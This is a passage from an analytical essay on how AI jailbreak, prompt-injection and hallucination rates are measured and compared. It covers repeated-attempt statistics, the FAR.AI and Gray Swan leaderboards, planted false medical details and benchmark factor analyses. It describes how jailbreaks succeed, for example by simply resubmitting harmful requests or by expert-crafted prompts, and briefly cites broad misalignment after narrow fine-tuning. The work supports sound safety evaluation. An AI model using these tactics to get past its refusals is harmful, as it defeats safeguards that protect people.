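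The 31% in the headline is the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's browser agent without its safeguards. A researcher studying the underlying model would want this figure, but a customer who will use the agent with its safeguards on needs the rate measured with them on. The comparison also shows a drawback of disclosure, since a company that publishes nothing about hidden instructions avoids headlines like this.

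Results also depend on the length of the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed commercial models for Cisco, which sells security products. They found that the models ranked differently under single-message attacks than under attacks spread over several messages.

### Why repeated attempts change the rate

If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

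1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is about 87%. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), reporting on the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have had about a 6.7% chance.

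Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal, which raises the chance of success next time, or the company may notice and suspend the account. Targets also differ in difficulty. In the invented cases below, the average chance per attempt is always 2%.

| How the 2% arises | After 15 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 2% chance | 26% | 87% |
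| 40% of targets have a 5% chance, the rest none | 21% | 40% |
| 2% of targets always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

A tester who knows only the average could badly misjudge the risk from a persistent attacker. If targets differ but attempts on the same target are independent, the formula overstates the risk.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with two Llama 2 models and 100 harmful requests. They tried 49 settings for how the models choose words, some more random than others. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% for most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

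### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They liken some published comparisons to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one.

Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival, both on the same Llama 2 model. For its own method, the study generated 392 responses to each request and counted only the one a scoring model rated most promising. The rival got one response per request. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The study's method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

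Repeating a harmful request can be nearly as effective as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted unaltered harmful requests 50 times each to another Llama 2 model, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. Anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the original request.

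The set of requests a model is supposed to refuse can also include acceptable ones, which make the model look unsafe if it answers them. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the study's ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

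Finally, a judge's misses and false alarms distort attack success rates as they do hallucination rates, and how often they occur may differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model but also flags 30% of failed ones, the measured rate will average 60%. If it catches 76% and flags 16% for the second, the measured rate will average 46%. The second model then looks considerably safer, although only the judge's error rates differ.

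Some of these errors link attack success rates to hallucination. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that judges sometimes count a hallucinated response as a successful jailbreak. A model that answered a weapons request with confident nonsense would then seem both less truthful and less secure. The two scores could therefore correlate even if the model never revealed anything dangerous.

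Most of the paper's examples involve old models, but its reasoning doesn't depend on their age. Red teaming is still useful, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, measures resistance as the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from June and July 2026 on models from four companies. The researchers sent requests through the companies' own programming interfaces, so the tests included any filters the companies apply there.

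A research team tried 1,500 jailbreaks on each model. Software assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The jailbreaks targeted 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

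| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cheapest and most expensive models therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The results in the table also depend heavily on the attacker. About 6% of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's on the same requests. Grok and Gemini were weakest in largely the same places under both approaches, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates across ten combinations of model and domain. Comparisons between models or domains may therefore be more reliable than any single rate.

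Cost has an advantage over a success rate because the tester doesn't have to choose an arbitrary number of attempts. It also reflects an attacker's options, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. But the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and Timm and colleagues present the figures as a measure of relative difficulty for anyone else. The cost could also fall because computing became cheaper, even if the model didn't change.

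The automated judge agreed with human labellers on 89.0% of 600 examples. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those error rates applied to every jailbreak, one with a reported success rate of 75% would actually succeed on about 98% of requests. That estimate is rough, because the judge may miss fewer successes when a jailbreak usually works, but FAR.AI probably undercounted successful attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that it doesn't affect the ranking because the judge's error rates were similar across models. Their argument is convincing for Grok and Gemini, where the judge missed 23.0% and 24.7% of successes, but less so for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because early tests produced few successful attacks on them from which to estimate the judge's miss rate.

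They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. If a jailbroken model invented a plausible but useless procedure, its answer would count as a security failure, and might also count as false in a hallucination test.

Refusal did not improve evenly across domains from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Stewart and colleagues had already found signs of several separate tendencies behind refusal on HarmBench, and this result also suggests that a developer can improve one part of refusal without improving the rest.

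### What a zero rules out

FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks succeeds, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the collection they came from would succeed. FAR.AI could assemble hundreds of millions of combinations, so many could work even if they were a tiny share of the total. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks outside the collection. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these are expensive to run, although they can be especially effective against well-defended models.

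According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, others have found a universal jailbreak that got one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI's tests covered only part of what an attacker might try. Its launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the ranking as a floor and not a clean bill of health. The two models resisted well-known attacks that require few resources and that worked on their competitors, but a buyer can't infer from the zero that an attack has no chance of succeeding.

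### Hidden instructions in the Gray Swan tracker

Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for hidden instructions. iAfrica, following a report by TechCrunch, reports the share of cases in which attackers compromised each model within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest share at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the 15 attacks were all different.

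Argon's 2.3% corresponds to about 0.16% per attack under the formula for independent attempts, and Nemotron's 94.3% corresponds to about 17%. Nemotron's rate is about 41 times Argon's after 15 attacks and about 110 times Argon's per attack. The ratio is smaller after 15 attacks because no rate can exceed 100%. With enough attempts, nearly every model would approach 100%, and the test would no longer distinguish between them. The per-attack figures are only illustrative, since some of the 15 attacks were presumably stronger than others.

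Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Part of this gap may come from the filters companies run around their closed models, which anyone hosting an open model would have to add. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that people who host a model themselves need to know how well it behaves by default, so the result without extra filters is the relevant one for them.

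FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer, but the tracker's best results are for Gemini 4. Google's models may therefore have done better against hidden instructions than against jailbreaks because the newer models are more resistant, because the two kinds of attack differ, or both. Finding out would require running both tests on the same version.

### When a hallucination is also a successful attack

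*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice false information in a medical question. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, the researchers wrote 300 queries, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign", and gave them to six chatbots.

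Omar and colleagues recorded a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. Adding a caution to the prompt reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choice less random did not significantly improve the rates.

The researchers call the result a hallucination rate but describe the planted details as adversarial attacks. The review of robustness tests in medicine lists the study under adversarial prompts and classifies its design as unlike real use, because the misrepresentation was intentional. The same answers can therefore count as evidence about hallucination in one table and robustness in another.

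Other medical studies label similar tests as either hallucination or attack. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) studied hallucination in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, using 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. They counted any substantive elaboration on the nonexistent item as unsupported. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* measured the success of attacks, some of which used invented guidelines and counterfeit research. The models recommended unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 trials (94.4%). In both cases the model relied on something false in its input, but the result was called a "hallucination" when the false item was a blood test and a "successful attack" when it was a guideline.

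Two properties can look related because the same answers count toward both. Suppose a tester asks two hospital AI assistants 200 questions each, 40 of which contain an invented detail. Both assistants get 8 of the 160 ordinary questions wrong. The first elaborates on 30 of the invented details and the second on 10.

| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on ordinary questions | 8/160 = 5% | 8/160 = 5% |
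| Hallucinations on all questions | 38/200 = 19% | 18/200 = 9% |
| Attack success rate | 30/40 = 75% | 10/40 = 25% |

If the tester reports only the bottom two rows, the assistant that is easier to attack also appears to hallucinate more. But the top row shows no difference in hallucination on ordinary questions.

The best way to avoid this is to classify each question by why the tester included it. Patients and doctors sometimes misremember the name of a test, so a hallucination benchmark should include questions with such mistakes about as often as they occur in practice. If the tester plants a false detail in every question to see whether the model will accept it, the result is an attack success rate. By this rule, the rates of 50% to 82% that Omar and colleagues found are attack success rates for an attacker who uses one invented detail and doesn't adapt it to the model. They don't measure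 how often the same chatbots hallucinate when patients ask ordinary questions.

### Average case and worst case

Suppose inputs of type i make up a share w_i of ordinary use, and the system fails on them with probability p_i. A hallucination rate estimates the average:

average failure rate = Σ w_i·p_i

An attacker who knew the system perfectly would send the type of message it fails on most often, so the relevant figure would be the largest p_i, whatever its weight. If the museum's chatbot receives 1,000 equally common types of message and fails on 90% of messages of one type and 0.1% of the rest, its average failure rate is about 0.19%. Ordinary visitors would rarely notice a problem, but an attacker who found the weak type would succeed nine times in ten.

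A security tester looks for rare inputs that a representative sample of questions would mostly miss. Fixing a chatbot's most common mistake could greatly reduce its hallucination rate without making it any harder to attack.

The consequences of a single failure also differ. If the chatbot gives one visitor the wrong opening hours, only that visitor's journey is wasted, but a visitor who gets the staff discount code can post it online for everyone. Similarly, Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a one-off lapse because an attacker can use a universal jailbreak repeatedly.

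A  public competition run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025 shows how much average and worst-case results can differ. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 participants launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models. Only about 3.4% of the attacks succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model failed at least once. According to Gray Swan's own summary, participants broke every model many times, for every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest.

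The 3.4% is an average over the attacks these participants happened to try, so it measures neither ordinary use nor the worst case. If another thousand beginners had joined and sent only weak attacks, the rate would have fallen without any of the 22 models becoming safer.

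## Whether the scores rise and fall together across models

If hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation reflected a single property, a model that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. Three large studies from August and September 2026 correlate safety scores across dozens of models. None was designed to test this claim, but two measured truthfulness and some form of resistance to harmful requests on the same models. Other experiments have changed one property of a model and recorded what happened to the rest.

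### Truthfulness and refusal

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Five benchmarks give models credit for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The other two are Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, and TruthfulQA.

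They analysed the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of each test-taker (here, each language model) together with the properties of each question. The probability that a model gives the rewarded answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates models above that ability from models below it. A model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if a is 2, but 62% if a is 0.5.

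This gave each model one estimated ability per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in ability and fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06) of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three-factor solution was the first to reach the usual minimum of 0.95 on the comparative fit index, another measure of fit, with a score of 0.97.

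| Factor | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model acting as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity measure for TruthfulQA, a classifier for Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness correlated with contextual harm at 0.65 but with truthfulness at only 0.01. Even if the 134 models were independent, the margin of error on the second correlation would be about 0.17, so a weak relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely, at least for these tests. Random error in the ability estimates pulls correlations towards zero, but it would have to be very large to reduce a strong correlation to 0.01.

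This is good evidence against a single construct covering truthfulness and refusal, but weaker evidence about resistance to attack, because strictness includes refusing questions a model should answer. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A museum chatbot that refused half its visitors' questions would count as strict, but it might still reveal the staff discount code to someone who worded the request to get around its refusals.

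AHB, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, comes closest to testing hostile inputs, since it tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the style changes. Its scores correlated with TruthfulQA scores at −0.56, so models that resisted these requests better tended to score lower on TruthfulQA. Two factors that correlate at 0.01 can't produce a correlation that strong by themselves. Something else must raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on the other, and the label "refusal strictness" doesn't describe it.

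The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of a standard test for how many factors to keep gave three, and another gave two. When the researchers fitted the factors directly to the individual answers, two factors scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity, but predictions for models left out of the fitting improved up to four factors, though the fourth helped only slightly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two.

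The sample includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 but none of the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. If the strongest models combine truthfulness and safety in a way that weaker ones don't, this analysis would miss it.

### Whether the factors deserve their names

Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it belongs to the truthfulness factor and correlates with TruthfulQA at 0.52. Perhaps both benchmarks reward a model for correcting a bad premise instead of going along with it. The factor rests on two benchmarks, and only one of them tests truthfulness, so it is a weak basis for a claim about truthfulness in general. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not necessarily validated constructs.

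The factors could also partly reflect differences between scoring methods (last column of the table). The four refusal-strictness benchmarks all use a language model as judge, the two contextual-harm benchmarks are the only ones that search for set phrases such as "I cannot", and no scoring method appears under two factors. In the invented grid of correlations earlier, tests in the same format agreed with one another in a similar way.

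The TruthfulQA scorer is also inconsistent. When the researchers sent the same questions to the same models again, the typical model got a different mark on 25% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Much of that noise averages out over 817 questions, but any bias in how the scorer treats a model's writing style would not.

Desai and colleagues tested the influence of scoring format across a wider set of benchmarks. They began with 56 and dropped eight, four because nearly all models scored alike and four because results depended heavily on how models laid out their answers. To compare the influence of format with that of concept, they used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, because each of these concepts is scored in more than one format. They then predicted how strongly the scores on each pair of benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the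 pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format.

When tests were divided into three formats (multiple choice, free text marked by exact match, and free text marked by a language model), the coefficient for a shared format was 0.275 and the coefficient for a shared concept was 0.138. When they were divided only into tests marked by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of other refusal tests.

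Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in tests of bias. A gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks did. If the gender tests measured gender bias, they should have agreed more with each other than with a race test.

Test format can't fully explain the three-factor result. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both use a language model as judge, which would normally push their scores in the same direction, yet the scores correlate negatively. The opposition between refusing and answering is therefore probably real. The separation between refusal and truthfulness is less certain, because the two sets of tests differ in both subject and scoring method.

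### Weak agreement under the same label

A correlation between hallucination and resistance to attack is hard to interpret unless different tests of each property agree with one another. Desai and colleagues compared how 53 models ranked on benchmarks with the same label. The rankings agreed consistently for capability benchmarks, such as those for knowledge and reasoning. They often agreed only weakly for benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection, where many correlations were close to zero or negative.

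They also checked individual answers by predicting held-out answers for each pair of benchmarks, first with one ability per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. They compared the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. For pairs with the same label, separate abilities improved AUC by 0.012 on average for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

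The largest improvement, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark. This is compatible with the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who put the two kinds of benchmark on one factor. The shared-ability model that Desai and colleagues used can't represent an inverse relation, whereas factor analysis can, by giving one of the benchmarks a negative loading.

Weak agreement means that researchers who pick different refusal benchmarks may get different answers. It doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Two tests of refusal may cover different requests for good reasons, and Desai and colleagues suggest that several safety concepts have more than one dimension. The pattern of weak agreement was similar for models released before and after October 2024, so it isn't just a product of older systems.

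The study's eleven labels don't include hallucination, robustness or data manipulation. The closest to hallucination is knowledge, which is scored by counting right answers, without separating wrong answers from abstentions. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about method than as a direct test of whether scores on the three components rise and fall together.

### Hallucination and hostile inputs in aiXamine

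The aiXamine suite comes closer to this comparison because it scores the same models on hallucination and on two kinds of resistance to attack. Its hallucination score averages seven tests, which cover short factual questions, misconceptions, self-contradiction and faithfulness to a supplied text. Its adversarial robustness score covers language tasks with altered wording, such as judging whether a review is positive after someone has swapped a few words. Its jailbreak robustness score covers disguised requests for harmful content, including some in code or cipher. Higher is better on all three scores.

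Deniz and colleagues correlated the scores under each heading across 121 models. Hallucination correlated at 0.73 with code security, and adversarial robustness at 0.75 with robustness to unfamiliar styles of text. Jailbreak robustness correlated at −0.39 with the over-refusal score, which is high when a model answers harmless questions. Privacy was nearly unrelated to most of the other headings. Its eight correlations had an average size of 0.13, and only two were statistically significant. The largest was 0.38, with safety alignment.

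They plot all the correlations but don't discuss how hallucination relates to the two kinds of attack. Their extended leaderboard allows a rough check, since it lists all nine scores for 42 models from selected families. Those scores give the following correlations.

| Pair of headings | Correlation across 42 listed models |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and adversarial robustness | 0.53 |
| Hallucination and jailbreak robustness | 0.37 |
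| Adversarial robustness and jailbreak robustness | 0.40 |

These models aren't a representative sample, and many are closely related. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.53 would run from about 0.27 to 0.72. The positive correlations are still the best support in these studies for the idea that hallucination and resistance to attack have something in common.

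The correlations give little support, however, to treating "resistance to attack" as a unit. Adversarial robustness correlates more strongly with hallucination (0.53) than with jailbreak robustness (0.40). A single factor would fit these three correlations perfectly, but three scores are too few to test a one-factor model.

Scores within each heading are uneven too. For a typical model and jailbreak test, the gap between the best and worst category was 47 points, compared with 28.1 for hallucination and 13.6 for unfamiliar styles. Deniz and colleagues conclude that resisting one style of jailbreak offers almost no guarantee of resisting another, but the gap alone can't establish that. Every model could score 47 points lower on ciphers than on role-play, and the models would still rank identically on both. Correlations between categories would show whether the rankings agree.

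Deniz and colleagues rescored everything with a second language model as judge, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.985, so the results depend little on which of the two judges they used. The judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for fluent answers, and that would raise the correlation between any headings they score.

### Capability as the common cause

If the scores share a common factor, general capability is the obvious candidate. According to Desai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Models have changed a great deal since then, but Desai and colleagues found something similar in 2026. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour,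 the correlation with capability was strongly negative.

The 0.53 correlation between hallucination and adversarial robustness would disappear after controlling for capability if each correlated with capability at about 0.73, according to the partial-correlation formula given earlier. The aiXamine leaderboard has no separate capability score to check this. But it includes families of models that differ in size and share a design and similar later training. Within a family, size is a reasonable stand-in for capability.

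| Model and size in billions of parameters | Hallucination | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 | 32.0 | 52.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 98.6 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 99.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 | 33.2 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 | 50.9 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 48.0 | 68.2 |

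In both families, hallucination and adversarial robustness scores improve together as the models get bigger. A larger model knows more facts and is less likely to misread a sentence because of an odd word. Jailbreak robustness rises with size in Qwen3.5 but falls slightly in Gemma 3, so it seems to depend more on how each company trained its models to refuse than on size. Privacy scores follow no consistent pattern.

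Most of the improvement in Qwen3.5 comes below 4 billion parameters. Deniz and colleagues found that improvement levels off similarly in the other families they examined, and argue that training matters more than size above that point. A sample with many tiny models will therefore tend to show stronger correlations than a sample of large ones, even on the same tests.

Some results from a study of models that take images as well as text give more support to a general factor. In *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 30 such models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Their suite, MultiTrust-X, divides these five areas into ten narrower ones. Overall trustworthiness correlated at 0.69 with general capability, measured on two separate benchmarks. If the 30 models were independent, the confidence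 interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.84.

A total can correlate with capability even if only some of its parts do, so the figure doesn't show that the parts of trustworthiness correlate with one another. Suppose four of ten equally weighted parts correlate at 0.7 with capability, and with one another only because of it, while the other six are unrelated to capability or to any other part. The total will still correlate at 0.70 with capability. Zhang and colleagues describe something close to this. Truthfulness, avoidance of toxic output and awareness of private information correlated to some degree, which they think may be because all three depend on seeing the picture correctly. Most of the other aspects correlated only weakly.

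Some of the 0.69 may also come from overlap between tests. Several MultiTrust-X truthfulness tasks test whether a model can recognise objects or work out what is happening in a scene, and general image benchmarks test the same skills. Removing those tasks from the total would give a fairer estimate of how well capability predicts the rest.

### One change that lowered every score

Retraining one model and testing it before and after gives better evidence about causes than comparing existing models.

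The most striking example in aiXamine involves distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher" model. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for its long written reasoning.

| Heading | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
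| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Hallucination | 62.0 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 |

The scores on the other three headings also fell. At face value, one change in training lowered all the scores together, as we would expect if they had a common cause, but the drops ranged from about one point to 69.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing step in distillation, in which the student also generates its own answers and is trained on how the teacher would have continued them. Without this correction, they argue, the student becomes so confident in the exact wording it has copied that a small change in the input can flip its answer. They compared the models' internal states on 50 altered prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity to the original model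 averaged 0.094 for the distilled model and 0.834 for a version distilled by another method that includes a correction of this kind.

That comparison shows that the distillation changed the model profoundly, but not why the scores fell. A score of 2.6 is too low for overconfidence alone to explain. The tasks in the adversarial test have two or three possible answers, such as "positive" or "negative", so a model that guessed would get at least a third of them right. The 10.0 for unfamiliar styles is also far below chance, and nobody had designed those texts to mislead the model. The distilled model probably often failed to give an answer the scorer could read, perhaps because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Counting the unreadable answers would show whether they explain the low scores.

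If this is what happened, the shared drop is partly due to formatting. A model that can't answer in the expected form will lose marks for truthfulness, robustness and much else, and an analyst could mistake its formatting errors for low trustworthiness. The collapse also doesn't occur in every model distilled from R1. Another, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 for adversarial robustness, about the same as much larger models on the list.

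### Training for one property at a time

Zhang and colleagues applied eight methods to a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each method was meant to reduce one kind of problem. Two targeted hallucination, two targeted altered images, and four targeted harmful or private content. The table includes five of the eight methods.

| Version of the model | Aim of the change | Truthfulness | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak resistance |
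|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 54.06 | 28.45 | 37.37 |
| RLAIF-V | Fewer hallucinations | 50.44 | 37.32 | 56.39 |
| FARECLIP | Resistance to altered images | 45.56 | 75.00 | 45.40 |
| SimCLIP | Resistance to altered images | 45.29 | 76.42 | 34.58 |
| VLGuard | Refusal of harmful requests | 47.95 | 34.44 | 97.63 |
| SPA-VL | Refusal of harmful requests | 48.05 | 29.57 | 91.82 |

(The truthfulness column covers errors that arise without misleading input.)

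FARECLIP and SimCLIP replace a model's image-processing component with one trained on deliberately altered pictures. Adversarial robustness more than doubled, but truthfulness fell by nearly nine points, apparently because the new, more robust component passes on less detail. Jailbreak resistance rose with one replacement and fell with the other. Training on refusals nearly eliminated jailbreaks but hardly affected resistance to altered images.

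Someone who believes in a common construct could fairly object that FARECLIP and SimCLIP only replace a model's image component. That doesn't change whatever makes the model careful with evidence, so it shouldn't be expected to reduce hallucination. RLAIF-V is a better test because it retrains the model on feedback about the accuracy of its answers, which might affect a common cause.

Zhang and colleagues' results are hard to interpret. Jailbreak resistance rose by 19 points and adversarial robustness by nine, but they write that resistance to harmful content did not improve significantly. The overall truthfulness score fell, even though the score for basic recognition tasks rose from 66.9 to 74.6. All eight methods, including some that don't change the model's parameters, lowered a separate score for resisting misleading input by 8 to 13 points. The drop is so uniform that I wonder whether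 they tested the original model under slightly different conditions. I wouldn't base a claim about a common cause on these figures.

How developers train a model for one property also affects the others. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to each request. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on only the better answers from the same collection. The preference-trained model resisted 77.87% of one type of image-based jailbreak, against 51.06% for the fine-tuned model. It scored slightly higher on basic recognition (73.03 against 71.10) but slightly lower on harder reasoning about images (52.89 against 54.68).

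In another comparison, the researchers rewrote the same refusal examples to include the reasoning behind each answer. The resulting model scored 70.03 on basic recognition, up from 66.05 with plain refusals, while its resistance to the same type of jailbreak stayed near 99%. Some of the loss of truthfulness therefore came from training on plain refusals, not from jailbreak resistance itself.

### Specialist training and its side effects

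Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data. After each of 216 training runs, he measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, and refusal by sending the model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and counting how many it didn't refuse. He calls this an attack success rate, but the requests used no jailbreaks, so it measures ordinary compliance with harmful requests.

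Results were mixed for the two models that had learned to refuse before the experiment. After basic fine-tuning on healthcare data, Gemma-2 2B became less truthful (by 6.9 percentage points) and more compliant (by 10.3). After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B's truthfulness and compliance both rose by about two points. Across all twelve combinations of model, field and type of data, the correlation between the changes in the two scores was about −0.44, so a loss of truthfulness tended to go with more compliance. Without the worst case, Gemma-2 on ordinary healthcare data, the correlation shrinks to about −0.24. Twelve results from two models are weak evidence either way.

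The third model, TinyLlama, complied with every harmful request before any fine-tuning. Its refusal rate could not fall, so its results can't show whether refusal and truthfulness decline together.

An error in the first version of the paper shows how easily a scoring mistake can make two traits look unrelated. Paramkusham detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but the software missed the curly apostrophes that some models use. Llama 3.2 1B therefore seemed to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests after legal training, when the corrected figure was 10.2%. Readers of that version would have seen truthfulness rise while safety collapsed, and might have taken this as strong evidence that the two are independent. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which make up "contextual harm" in the three-factor study, also rely on matching text.

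Paramkusham also tried three ways of preserving safety during specialist training, and none reduced compliance in the two models that already refused. Preference training changed neither measure, mainly because the models barely learned to tell better answers from worse ones. Mixing general "safety" examples into the specialist data raised compliance by nearly ten percentage points on average. Despite the label, most of those examples were helpful answers rather than refusals, and training Gemma-2 on similar examples alone raised its compliance from 1.5% to 24.5%.

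Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want across many unrelated situations. One would expect this result if training sometimes acts on a general disposition instead of a single skill, and it is the strongest reason to keep considering a common cause.

But it doesn't establish that hallucination, data manipulation and adversarial manipulation have a common cause. A model could give harmful advice on many subjects and still be accurate about birthdays and hard to fool with a doctored leaflet. A direct test would measure all three problems in both the original and the fine-tuned model. If narrow training made all three worse by more than a general loss of ability could explain, that would be good evidence for a common construct.

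### The missing score for data manipulation

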